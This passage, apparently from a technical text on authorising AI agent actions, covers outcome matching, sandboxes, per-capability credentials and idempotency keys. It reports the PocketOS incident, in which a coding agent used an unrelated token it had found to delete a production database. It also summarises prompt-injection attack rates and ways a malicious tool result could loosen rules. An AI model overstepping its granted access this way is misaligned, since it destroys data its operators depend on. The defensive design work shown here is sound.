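Resolving a filter helps only if someone notices that the result is wrong. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes a case where nobody noticed. S3 is Amazon's storage service, and many other services depend on it. On 28 February 2017, an engineer was investigating why S3's billing system was running slowly. Following an established playbook, the engineer ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used, but entered one input incorrectly.

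The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that supported two other subsystems. One subsystem tracked the location of every stored object in the region, and the other allocated space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 did not return to normal until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update its public status page because the console for editing it relied on S3.

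Amazon concluded that the tool had allowed the removal of too much capacity too quickly. It made two changes:

- The tool now removes capacity more slowly.
- It refuses any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

An authorisation artefact might not have prevented the outage, because if the proposal had contained the wrong input, the digest would have matched it. A list of the selected servers would have given an approver a chance to spot the mistake, but the approver could still have missed it. The minimum-capacity rule works whatever the engineer types, because it depends only on how much capacity would remain. It does not stop a small mistaken removal, but S3's designers expected the service to survive one.

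Cloudflare's outage also showed that slower removal gives people time to react. Three quarters of the prefixes survived because the task worked through them gradually. An executor could similarly delete 4,000 approved records in batches and check the service's health after each one. However, once it has committed the first batch, it can no longer undo the whole deletion as a single transaction.

### What the fields of a call cannot show

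All these safeguards limit which objects a request selects, but not what the target service does as a result. If the database deletes an account's orders along with the account, removing the 12 test accounts may also remove hundreds of orders, and the reported count is usually still 12.

Wang tested a harmless example with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had approval to run one exact command in Git, the standard tool for recording versions of software. The command saved the current work as a "commit", a recorded set of changes, with the message "wip". The test repository also contained a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit. This hook added every changed file, including a page of notes with an unfinished edit that nobody meant to commit.

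The commit contained the unintended edit in nine of 20 runs (45%). In eight of these, the agent ran the approved command unchanged; in the ninth, it added a harmless command to display the status. The approved commit did not run in the other 11 runs, so it included the unintended edit every time it ran. In ten of those 11, the agent tried to commit less than was approved, and Claude Code refused because the command did not match the approval. In the last, the agent didn't try to commit. Wang built the repository for this purpose, so the 45% rate does not indicate how often such hooks cause trouble in practice.

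Checking the call's fields could not have prevented this, because the command was exactly the one approved. Without the hook, the same command would have committed only what the developer intended. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agent transactions, states the general rule that if a valid sequence of events and a violating one look identical to a checking mechanism, the mechanism cannot reliably allow only the valid one.

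*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this limit using 38 pairs of business tasks. The two tasks in each pair looked identical before execution, but one had a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the information available beforehand and allowed 8 of the 38 pairs, so it let 8 harmful tasks through and stopped 30 harmless ones. A better model would have faced the same trade-off, because any decision based on that information applied to both tasks in a pair. A check of the results after execution classified all 76 tasks correctly.

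### Comparing the outcome with the approval

The same paper presents EffectMatch, a program that requests approval of an outcome instead of a call. Its main example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The approved outcome, A, is a list of permanent changes. In this example, A has one entry, which changes the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The observed outcome, E, is the list of changes the operation makes. If the database has a script that also inserts a notification, E has two entries.

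EffectMatch requires E to equal A, including the number of times each change occurs. This is stricter than the subset condition because it also rejects an operation that does less than was approved. The result is exact if the lists match, diverged if they don't, and indeterminate if the program cannot confirm that it has detected every change.

For the invoice, the process works like this:

1. The application works out A from the user's request, the current data and its business rules. The agent has no part in this, since it could otherwise approve its own mistake.
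2. EffectMatch puts A in a signed licence that is valid for one execution and tied to the current state of the task. If someone blocks the supplier after approval, the state changes and the licence no longer works.
3. It marks the licence as used. A crash from this point on does not make the licence usable again.
4. It checks every route by which the database account could make a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each route, and it stops if it finds one that it can't classify. Otherwise it runs the command inside a database transaction that it keeps open.
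5. Recording scripts on the relevant tables note each change, including those made by other scripts. EffectMatch compares this record with A.
6. If they differ, it rolls back the transaction, so the invoice stays pending and no notification remains. If they match, it rechecks the conditions and commits that transaction and no other.
7. It saves the decision, and later tasks may start only if the saved result is exact.

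To test this, Zhang and colleagues added faults to tasks from public benchmarks, such as a hidden extra write, a missing row, a changed value or a repeated step. The table shows how many incorrect results each method made permanent. For the database tasks, the conventional check was a set of rules about permitted commands and tables. For the business tasks, it was cancellation after any tool error.

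| Test | No check | Conventional check | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks, three kinds of fault | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks, four kinds of fault | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks, a step omitted | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks, a step repeated | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In a separate test, the rules for database commands stopped all nine unapproved writes that appeared in the command itself. EffectMatch completed all 618 fault-free runs of the 206 tasks, while cancelling after errors lost 21 of those runs, in which the sequence had recovered from an error. Repeating a step made no difference to the outcome in 27 of the 36 runs on the 12 business tasks, and EffectMatch accepted all 27 because it checks the result.

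When the researchers switched off the comparison, all 27 faulty results in the first test and all 117 in the second went through. They also removed six mechanisms one at a time, including the single-use rule and the check that the committed result is the one examined. Each removal caused the predicted failure in all 20 runs.

Three agent set-ups then worked through six tasks in a total of 108 runs. Every run produced the right result, with or without EffectMatch, so the test shows that the check can work alongside real agents but not that it catches their mistakes. A fault in how the integration ended a task initially prevented three correct results from being saved, but reruns succeeded after the fault was fixed.

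EffectMatch added a small delay, typically 1.08 milliseconds on 18 tasks in a local simulator. For a PostgreSQL operation with five changes, checking the routes for lasting changes raised the typical time from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds. EffectMatch also locks the relevant tables until it has decided, which could hold up other users of a busy database, but the timing tests did not measure this.

The zeros in the table depend on EffectMatch having the correct answer beforehand. For the 206 tasks, that answer was the saved result of an earlier fault-free run. For the other 15, the researchers wrote the rules for calculating the approved outcome by hand. Writing rules by hand is practical for a repeated operation such as a refund, because a team can write them once, but it is much harder for work that differs every time. The researchers implemented only three of the 21 database tasks in their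 source benchmark. Some of the others needed further set-up, and some required the agent to create new functions or permission rules.

Requiring an exact match also means deciding which differences are harmless. In the shopping tests, EffectMatch ignored the automatically generated IDs of new basket items, because nobody could have predicted them. For the 12 test accounts, A might list the 12 deleted accounts and their 12 saved addresses but leave out the database's own log entries.

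The method is weaker outside a database. A payment provider doesn't let the executor inspect a refund before making it permanent, so EffectMatch can only build the request from the approved outcome and read the result afterwards. In 40 tests on the code-hosting site GitHub, it detected every change to an issue's title and stopped the next step. It did not undo the changes and couldn't identify who made them.

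### When only a sandbox or a limit at the target will do

Sometimes nobody can list an action's effects in advance. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal, gives the example of a request to "investigate the failed deployment", which sounds harmless but may lead to reading files, starting programs, opening network connections, using credentials and changing configurations. Installing a software package or running a project's tests can likewise run scripts that the approver has never seen.

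The alternative is to restrict the environment. Let R be the set of all effects possible from where the command runs. If R ⊆ P, the command cannot leave its scope, and nobody has to predict what it will do. A sandbox keeps R small by giving the command only a copy of the files it needs, with no network, credentials or access to other folders. Sharma and Shah point to Linux features that can enforce such limits, including filters on the requests a program may make to the operating system.

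A sandbox can also let the executor check the result of an unpredictable command before it takes effect. For the commit, the executor could work in a temporary copy of the repository, let the hook run, and compare the changed files with the approved list. It would publish the commit only if they matched, so the unfinished notes would stay in the copy.

A refund cannot happen in a sandbox, because it has to change something outside. The limit must therefore be set at the target service, where it applies whatever the request looks like. Examples are a daily refund limit at the payment provider, a maximum number of rows in the database, or Amazon's minimum capacity.

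Ordinary permissions are a poor substitute for limits on quantity. Kaya and colleagues ran a fixed set of mistakes, without any model, against databases configured according to their vendors' advice on least privilege. The restricted accounts prevented all 12 deletions of whole tables or similar objects, but only three of 12 mass deletions of rows and none of six mass updates. An account that may delete one row can usually delete them all, and in MongoDB, a widely used database, a deletion with an empty filter still emptied the whole collection. A filter that searched commands for dangerous patterns did better, stopping six of the mass deletions and all six updates. However, the same people had written the patterns and the mistakes in the same week. (Credentials that permit too much are the subject of the next section.)

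In these scripted tests, backups recovered every protected row on all four database systems that Kaya and colleagues tried. The conditions were ideal because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake, and nobody changed the data in between. A real restore may lose legitimate changes made after the backup, such as a morning's orders, and it cannot undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

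If the target service offers neither a preview nor a limit, the executor can delete the 12 accounts one at a time by identifier, check the database after the first deletion, and stop if anything unexpected has changed. This is slow and may leave the job half done, but it lets the executor catch an unexpected effect after one deletion instead of 12.

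## Giving each capability its own identity

Every check described so far runs in the executor's own code. If that code has a bug or an attacker takes control of it, the payment provider receives requests with a valid login, and only that login's permissions limit the damage. This login is the executor's service identity, the account or credential that software uses to authenticate to a target service.

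### A domain token that could delete a database

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an API token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but one call with it deleted the production volume.

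Reports differ on whether the agent used an AWS key or a Railway token. Smith (2026) writes that it was an AWS key in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, an article based on an interview with the head of a security vendor. But Crane describes a Railway token, and so does Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). Both print the same command to Railway's API. Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame, so their agreement on this point is good evidence that it was a Railway token.

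They also disagree about how narrow the token could have been. Crane wrote that users can't limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and says this one covered the whole account because the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Those three types limit where a token works. The only listed option that limits which operations a token can perform is a separate OAuth login for third-party apps.

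A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, whichever environment it covered. A token restricted to staging would also have prevented it but couldn't have managed the live service's domains, while one restricted to production would have allowed the deletion. Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it, as an executor does, would also have worked.

The volume's own backups seemed to have been deleted with it, so PocketOS relied on a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data. Railway's API now holds each deletion for 48 hours so that customers can undo it.

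### Four ways to assign identities

The table compares four arrangements for the shop's refunds, and the damage each allows if the refund code fails:

| Arrangement | What the login permits | What a failure in the refund code can do |
|---|---|---|
| One shared account | Everything the shop does at the payment provider, including payouts to bank accounts | Send the shop's balance to an attacker's bank account |
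| One identity per agent | Everything the support agent's work needs, such as refunds and cancelled subscriptions | Refund any charge and cancel any customer's subscription |
| One identity per capability | Refunds on any charge | Refund any charge, up to the provider's limits |
| One identity per decision | A refund of 4000 cents on ch_81, for five minutes | Issue the approved refund, perhaps more than once |

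Most of the benefit comes from removing permission to make payouts, which can go anywhere. A refund normally goes back to the card that paid, so an attacker who can only issue refunds needs a suitable charge to profit from.

An identity per agent is useful for records because it shows which agent asked for what, but it is a poor basis for permissions. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need, and the agent holds all of them during every task. With an identity per capability, the policy engine can still consider which agent is asking, while the executor uses the same login for refunds whichever agent requests them.

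The limits in the table protect against a bug in the refund code, but they protect against an attacker who controls the executor only if the refund code runs as a separate process that cannot obtain the other logins. If one process can log in under any of twenty identities, an attacker who controls that process can use all twenty.

### From the action type to the login

For the refund, the executor goes through these steps:

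1. It reads the action type from the verified request and looks it up in a fixed table, which pairs "refund" with the identity "shop-refunds". If the table has no entry, it refuses.
2. The refund process proves to a credential issuer which program it is.
3. The issuer returns a credential that lasts a few minutes, works only at the payment provider and permits only refunds.
4. The executor sends the request with this credential, and the provider checks its own permissions before moving any money.
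5. The executor discards the credential and gives the agent only the result.

The agent's request has no field for choosing an identity. If it had one, an agent could ask for the login with payout rights, and the executor would become the confused deputy described earlier.

The proof of identity replaces a stored password, which the executor would otherwise need to fetch its other secrets. Anyone who copied that password could fetch them too. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and its implementation SPIRE give running programs cryptographic identities, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains. Software on the machine checks facts about the process, such as which container it runs in, and issues a short-lived certificate. The name in the certificate, such as `spiffe://shop.example/executor/refund`,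 identifies the program but grants no permissions.

Permissions come from the exchange in the third step, for which OAuth has a standard called token exchange. A program presents one token and receives another, which the issuer can restrict to a particular service, resource or scope. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from Cloudflare, Silverlock recommends also tying the new token to a cryptographic key that never leaves the software around the model, so that a thief needs both the token and the key. The standard for this, DPoP, covers only the type of request and the address it goes to, not the body, where the refund's amount usually is. The executor therefore still has to compare the amount with the artefact.

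Some outside services accept only long-lived API keys. The executor can't shorten the life of such a key, but a vault can release it only to the refund process, and staff can replace it regularly.

Error messages and debugging logs sometimes repeat the whole request, including the login, so the executor should build its reply to the model from a fixed list of fields that excludes the credential. The PocketOS agent could also read files on the machine, so leaving the credential out of the reply is of little use if it is in a configuration file the agent can read.

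NIST is working from the same standards. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), considers how organisations could apply existing tools such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew over 600 formal responses. NIST then published a blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). None of these is a finished standard that a team could test an executor against.

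### How much excess permission agents have

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined nine of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. Six requested broader permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 API methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although its interface advertised only reading.

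MiniScope calculates the smaller set. It takes each OAuth permission and lists the methods that it allows. If one permission's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy. Names are a poor guide to this order. In Outlook, for example, "Mail.Read" looks like a part of "Mail.ReadWrite" but isn't. Picking the narrowest permission for each call separately doesn't always give the best total either, because many methods accept several permissions (24 of the 37 in Google Calendar). MiniScope therefore solves a small optimisation problem:

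```
minimise    the total cost of the chosen permissions
such that   at least one chosen permission covers each planned call
cost        = the number of methods a permission allows
```

MiniScope asks the user to approve any new permissions. The agent receives only a session token, which Gmail does not accept. MiniScope checks each call and replaces the token with the user's real credential, much as an executor would.

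The MiniScope evaluation used ten real applications and requests written by a language model. When models chose the permissions instead, the commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and the open ones in 20% to 34%. For tasks across several applications, a run took 4.91 seconds without permission checks, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.50 with a model choosing the permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

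MiniScope does not stop misuse within a permission. An agent with permission to send Slack messages can usually message anyone in the workspace, and a refund permission has the same weakness. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found this gap in the agent frameworks it audited. By default, those frameworks control which tools an agent may use but do not authorise each call.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) also restricts the arguments of calls. A rule can allow Slack messages only to "alice", and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, then checks whether each change would allow any new calls. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, while those that widen them need approval.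 On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without a defence and 1.0% succeeded with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A simpler defence that removed unneeded tools but didn't restrict the arguments of the rest let more attacks through on AgentDojo than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. The main tests approved every widening of the rules automatically, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules and doesn't test the solver's guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad changes. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

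*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its restrictions. Nothing would prevent that under automatic approval. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules.

For the refund, Progent would be part of the policy engine, since a language model writes its rules. It could stop an agent from proposing a refund to the wrong customer. It wouldn't help if the executor's code then failed, because the payment provider doesn't enforce Progent's rules.

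Such systems are hard to compare. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. It argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

### When no permission is the smallest

MiniScope's calculation assumes that a single number can rank permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested that assumption on the permission tables Microsoft and Google publish. Xu calls a set of permissions minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set allows only some of its operations. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had several minimal sets, none contained in another. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables'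 structure, so these rates do not measure how often working agents face the problem.

For example, a program that only needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could use either of two permissions. The "bigquery" permission allows 286 methods across ten services and includes the right to change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. A solver that minimises the number of methods would pick the "bigquery" permission and give the program write access it doesn't need.

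Two Microsoft permissions are each minimal for listing and creating grants of access to applications, but one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, the highest on its scale. When Xu asked six frontier models to choose from lists of sufficient permissions, they chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of writes, the services reached and the administrative powers included.

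Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. This favours one identity per capability, because a person can choose once, when setting up the refund login. A system that creates a new identity for each decision has to choose in software every time.

### A new identity for each decision

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose such a system. Their "Execution Identity" is a temporary credential derived from the record of one approved decision. To shut down a cloud server, for example, the system works as follows:

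1. It writes a structured record of the proposed change, the relevant facts, the policy and the risk. The record also sets a boundary: this action, on this server, within five minutes, and only if the server no longer carries traffic.
2. Several independent evaluators examine the record. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk one needs four from at least three.
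3. A broker asks AWS for a temporary session, with a policy generated from the boundary.
4. The broker checks the traffic again and then shuts down the server.

The central rule is that the credential's scope may be narrower than the boundary but never wider. An ordinary identity for shutting down servers could shut down any of them, whereas this credential works on only one. It typically lasts 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergencies.

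He and Yu built a prototype and ran it on 10,000 simulated changes, 2,400 of them unsafe. They caution that even a perfect containment score on such a test would show only that the software enforced its own rules in a controlled setting. They also assume that the broker is uncompromised and that the target platform enforces the limits.

The second assumption is the difficult one for a refund. AWS can restrict a session to one server, but a payment provider may offer only the permission "create refunds", with no way to restrict it to ch_81 or 4000 cents. In that case, He and Yu require the broker either to add a checking layer or to refuse to issue the credential. The checking layer would have to run separately from the executor, because a layer in the same process fails along with it. The traffic check has the same weakness, since the broker performs it, not AWS. A five-minute credential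 also doesn't prevent a second use before it expires, which hardly matters for shutting down a server but can matter a great deal for a refund.

Cloudflare's design issues a credential for each task, which may include many actions. In Silverlock's example, a nightly job collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. A template written in advance lists what the job may do. When the job starts, the system keeps only the permissions that the person or service behind the job also has and that the data's owners allow. Software outside the model then checks each action against the remaining permissions.

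The permissions can shrink during the task but never grow. When the job requests protected data, the Trust Ratchet closes the routes to the processor and to vendor support, leaving only the finance channel. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. This guards against a leak that a fixed login can't stop, in which the job reads the ledger and then sends its contents in a message, using two actions that are each permitted.

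Silverlock gives no measurements, and the design suits the network services Cloudflare sells. A credential for a whole task also gives an executor more permissions than one for a single capability, because a task that refunds a customer and cancels a subscription needs both permissions. The task limits therefore fit better in the policy engine, while the executor keeps a separate login for each capability.

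### What the extra identities cost

A shop with 20 capabilities and separate test, staging and live environments would need 60 identities instead of one. Each needs an owner, a set of permissions and a way to revoke it. It is easiest to give a new identity too many permissions, as happened with PocketOS's token. A team can reduce the work by generating the identities from the same file that defines the executor's actions, and by starting with the capabilities that move money, delete data or change permissions.

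Silverlock suggests using logs to correct the permissions. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it, and if refusals keep causing legitimate work to fail, it proposes adding the missing permission. A person has to review both kinds of proposal, because an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

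Coarse permissions at the target service are harder to fix, because the team doesn't control them. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined apps from Google's marketplace and concluded that many have to fetch more data than they need and filter it themselves, because Google's permissions are too broad. Splitting an account into twenty identities achieves little if the service gives each of them the same broad permission.

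Relying on a credential issuer is the most serious drawback. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one is stolen, but the issuer can create new ones at will. In AWS, a session policy can only narrow the permissions of the role it starts from, so He and Yu's broker needs standing access to a role broad enough for every action it might approve. An attacker who takes over the broker can request that role without the narrowing policy. An outage at the issuer also stops every refund.

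In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs.

The issuer can require and check the signed artefact before releasing a refund credential, so an attacker who controls only the executor can't get one without an approved refund. A separate issuer for payments limits what an attacker gains by taking over the database issuer. If the payments issuer is compromised, a daily refund limit at the payment provider still holds, provided that none of the issuer's credentials can change the limit.

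## Making an action take effect only once

The executor has redeemed the artefact, logged in as "shop-refunds" and asked the payment provider to refund 4000 cents on ch_81. Then the connection drops. If the executor gives up, the customer may get nothing. If it sends the request again, the customer may get 80 dollars. (A provider that refuses to refund more than the original charge would stop this only if the customer had paid less than 80 dollars.)

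The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the executor sends with every attempt at the same action so that the target service carries it out at most once.

### The algorithm

The policy engine fixes the key when it authorises the refund and puts it in the artefact. The executor then does three things:

1. In one database transaction, it redeems the artefact and inserts a row with the key, the request's digest and the status "in progress".
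2. It calls the payment provider and sends the same key.
3. When the response arrives, it stores the result in the row and changes the status to "done".

The first step might look like this:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE artefacts SET state = 'consumed'
  WHERE id = 'a-5512' AND state = 'issued' AND expires_at > now();
INSERT INTO actions (key, digest, status)
  VALUES ('k-7f3a', '9c1e...', 'in progress');
-- each statement changed one row:  COMMIT
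-- anything else:                   ROLLBACK
```

The database allows each key only once, so a second insertion of k-7f3a fails. As with redemption, if workers looked up the key in a separate step first, two of them could both go ahead.

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose standard web responses for repeated requests. An executor can use the same ones:

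| What arrives | What the executor does | Proposed status code |
|---|---|---|
| Same key, same arguments, action done | Returns the stored result without calling the provider | The normal response |
| Same key, same arguments, action in progress | Reports that the action is under way and starts nothing | 409 |
| Same key, different arguments | Refuses | 422 |
| No key | Refuses | 400 |

The executor compares digests to check whether the arguments differ. If a repeated request asks for 400 dollars under the key of the 40-dollar refund, returning the stored result would mislead the caller into thinking the customer had received 400 dollars.

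### Two workers and a crash

Two copies of the executor, worker A and worker B, share the database. At noon, worker A inserts the row and sends the refund request with its key. The provider pays the customer 40 dollars. Worker A's machine fails before storing the result, so the row still has the status "in progress". A minute later, worker B finds the row and takes over.

Worker B can't tell from the row how far worker A got. If worker B sends the request with a new key, the customer gets a second 40 dollars. If it sends the original key to a provider that honours keys, the customer is paid once in every case:

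| What happened to worker A | What the provider does with worker B's request |
|---|---|
| It crashed before sending anything | Pays the refund |
| It crashed after the provider had paid | Returns the first result and pays nothing |
| It is only slow, and the provider is still working | Returns a conflict error, so worker B waits and tries again |

If worker A was just slow and sends its request after worker B has finished, the provider recognises the key again, unless it has already deleted it.

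### Why the executor's own table is not enough

The executor and an outside provider can't share a transaction, so the executor must either update the row first or send the refund first. If it marks the refund as done before calling the provider, a crash in between leaves a record of a refund that never happened. If it marks the refund as done afterwards, a crash in between leaves a refund with no record, and a retry sends the refund again.

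The provider can avoid this gap by saving the key in the same transaction as the payment. Munjal, in slides for a 2026 conference of MCP developers in India, gives this rule for tools in general and says that idempotency doesn't exist unless the server enforces it.

When the target is the shop's own database, the executor can keep its table there. It can then delete the 12 test accounts and insert the key in one transaction, so that after a crash the database contains either both changes or neither.

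Munjal also recommends absolute changes over relative ones. Setting a stock level to 7 has the same result if the request arrives twice, while a repeated request to add one raises the stock by two. But if a colleague corrects the stock to 5 before a late repeat arrives, the repeat sets it back to 7. To prevent this, Munjal advises applying the change only if the record still has the expected version.

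Even with a provider that honours keys, the executor needs its own table. Without it, worker B would not have the original key.

### One redemption, several attempts

An artefact works only once, yet the executor may have to send the refund three times. These rules don't conflict, because the artefact permits one refund and places no limit on network requests. The executor redeems it once, which creates the row. From then on, any worker may send another attempt under the row's key without presenting the artefact again. (How many attempts to allow is a separate question, covered later.)

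The executor therefore has to redeem the artefact and insert the key in one transaction. If it redeemed the artefact first and crashed before inserting the key, the artefact would be used up and no worker would have anything to resume.

If the executor redeemed an artefact before it expired, it can reasonably retry the action afterwards, for example eleven minutes after approval under a ten-minute limit. However, it should check before each attempt that a manager hasn't withdrawn the approval, because the first attempt may never have reached the provider and the retry could be the one that moves the money. If the approval has been withdrawn, the executor should stop sending and find out whether an earlier attempt succeeded.

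The result of rechecking the charge is harder to interpret. The charge's version may have changed because a colleague refunded the customer by hand, or because the executor's own first attempt worked. The executor has to look at the refunds on the charge to find out which.

### Where the key comes from

Every attempt at one refund needs the same key, and two refunds that the shop intends to make need different ones. The earlier example of two broken cups, with two separate 20-dollar refunds on one charge, tests the second requirement:

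| Source of the key | A retry of one refund | Two intended refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A new random value for each attempt | May pay twice | Both paid |
| A hash of the arguments | May pay twice if the agent rewords the request | Second one lost |
| The artefact's identifier | Safe, unless the policy engine issues a second artefact for the same approval | Both paid |
| The approval's identifier and an item number | Safe | Both paid |

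Hashing the arguments to recognise retries fails with agents, although it needs no storage. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), an article on an engineering blog, explains why. After a timeout, the model reasons again with the error in its context and writes a new call instead of resending a saved request. If the new call contains a reworded argument or an extra field, the hash changes and the service treats the retry as a new action. Converting the arguments to a canonical form doesn't undo such rewording.

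An earlier article from tianpan.co (2026) recommends deriving the idempotency key from the structure of the agent's run instead of anything the model wrote. That is better, but if the run fails, a second run may pick up the same support ticket and generate a different key. The approval is a more stable source because it exists independently of any run.

An approval-based key also handles the duplicates that Xu and colleagues found, where the policy engine issued two artefacts for one approval. Both artefacts carry the same key, so the second insertion fails and the executor returns the existing result. In the cups example, each refund has its own approval and therefore its own key. If a manager approves both refunds at once, the policy engine numbers them 1 and 2 so that their keys differ.

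This key should not include the arguments. If it included the amount, changing 40 dollars to 400 would produce a new key, and the executor would treat the request as a new action. Without the amount, the key still matches but the digest does not, so the executor refuses the request.

An approval's identifier should be long and random. Jena and colleagues warn that if keys are easy to guess, an attacker may be able to fetch stored responses that belong to other clients. To prevent this, they suggest that the server look up each key together with something specific to the client. Customers' email addresses are also a poor source for keys. *Idempotent requests*, part of the payment company Stripe's documentation, advises against putting personal data in them.

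### A key with a time bucket

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, add the time to a hash of the arguments:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

A time bucket is the current time rounded down to a fixed interval. With five-minute buckets, a refund sent at 12:04:50 is in the 12:00 bucket. If the executor recomputes the key for a retry at 12:05:20, the bucket is 12:05 and the key changes, so the provider may pay the refund twice.

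The opposite error can occur with the refunds for the cups. If the agent requests one 20-dollar refund at 12:01 and the other at 12:03, both requests have the same key, so the provider pays the first and returns its result for the second. The customer gets 20 dollars instead of 40, but the executor's records show two successful refunds.

Changing the length of the bucket only exchanges one error for the other. If the first request comes at a random moment, the chance that an identical request g seconds later gets the same key in buckets of w seconds is:

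```
P(same key) = 1 − g/w   if g < w
P(same key) = 0         otherwise
```

The probability of sharing a key with the first request should be 1 for a retry and 0 for a second intended refund. With five-minute buckets, a retry after 30 seconds gets a new key 10% of the time, while two refunds two minutes apart share a key 60% of the time. With one-day buckets, these figures become 0.03% and 99.9%. The formula cannot do better because a retry and a second refund differ only in when they happen.

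The printed algorithm, however, takes the key as an input and reuses it when the wrapper retries. The first error therefore occurs only when software recomputes the key, such as after a restart or when the agent repeats its call. Storing the key prevents that error, but intended refunds can still be merged.

The key is part of a wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues put around an agent's tools. When a response is ambiguous, the wrapper checks whether the intended effect has already happened, and retries only if it has not. They tested it in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. In one, the agent activates a customer's account and sends a single welcome message, and in the other it records an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts at three levels. The main comparison had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, level and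 method.

At the highest fault level, runs with a duplicated effect fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Runs with repeated messages apparently still count as successes, since a fifth of the successful runs contained a duplicated effect.

In two of Mansoor and colleagues' six comparisons, the reduction in duplicates was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622), although they describe it as significant in every setting. The baseline was also weak, because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking.

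More importantly, the experiment does not show whether these keys helped, because the baseline had neither keys nor checks and the full wrapper had both. A third version checked but never retried. On the customer task at the middle level of faults, it produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the baseline. The results do support checking before a retry, which the next section examines.

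The remaining duplicates are puzzling, because a tool that honoured one key per action should have produced none. A possible cause is that the algorithm, as printed, allows one retry per call and returns "failure" after sending it, without reading the response. An agent that receives this false failure may well call the tool again.

### How long a key lasts

A service can't keep every key forever, and a retry after it has deleted the key is a new request. Stripe's rules show how much the details matter. Its older interface, API v1, covers most of its services, and Stripe's *API v2 overview* compares it with the newer one:

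| | API v1 | API v2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long a key protects a request | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Repeat after a success | The saved response | An updated response, with no new changes |
| Repeat after a failure | The saved response, even if it was an error | Stripe tries the failed work again |
| Requests that accept keys | POST | POST and DELETE |

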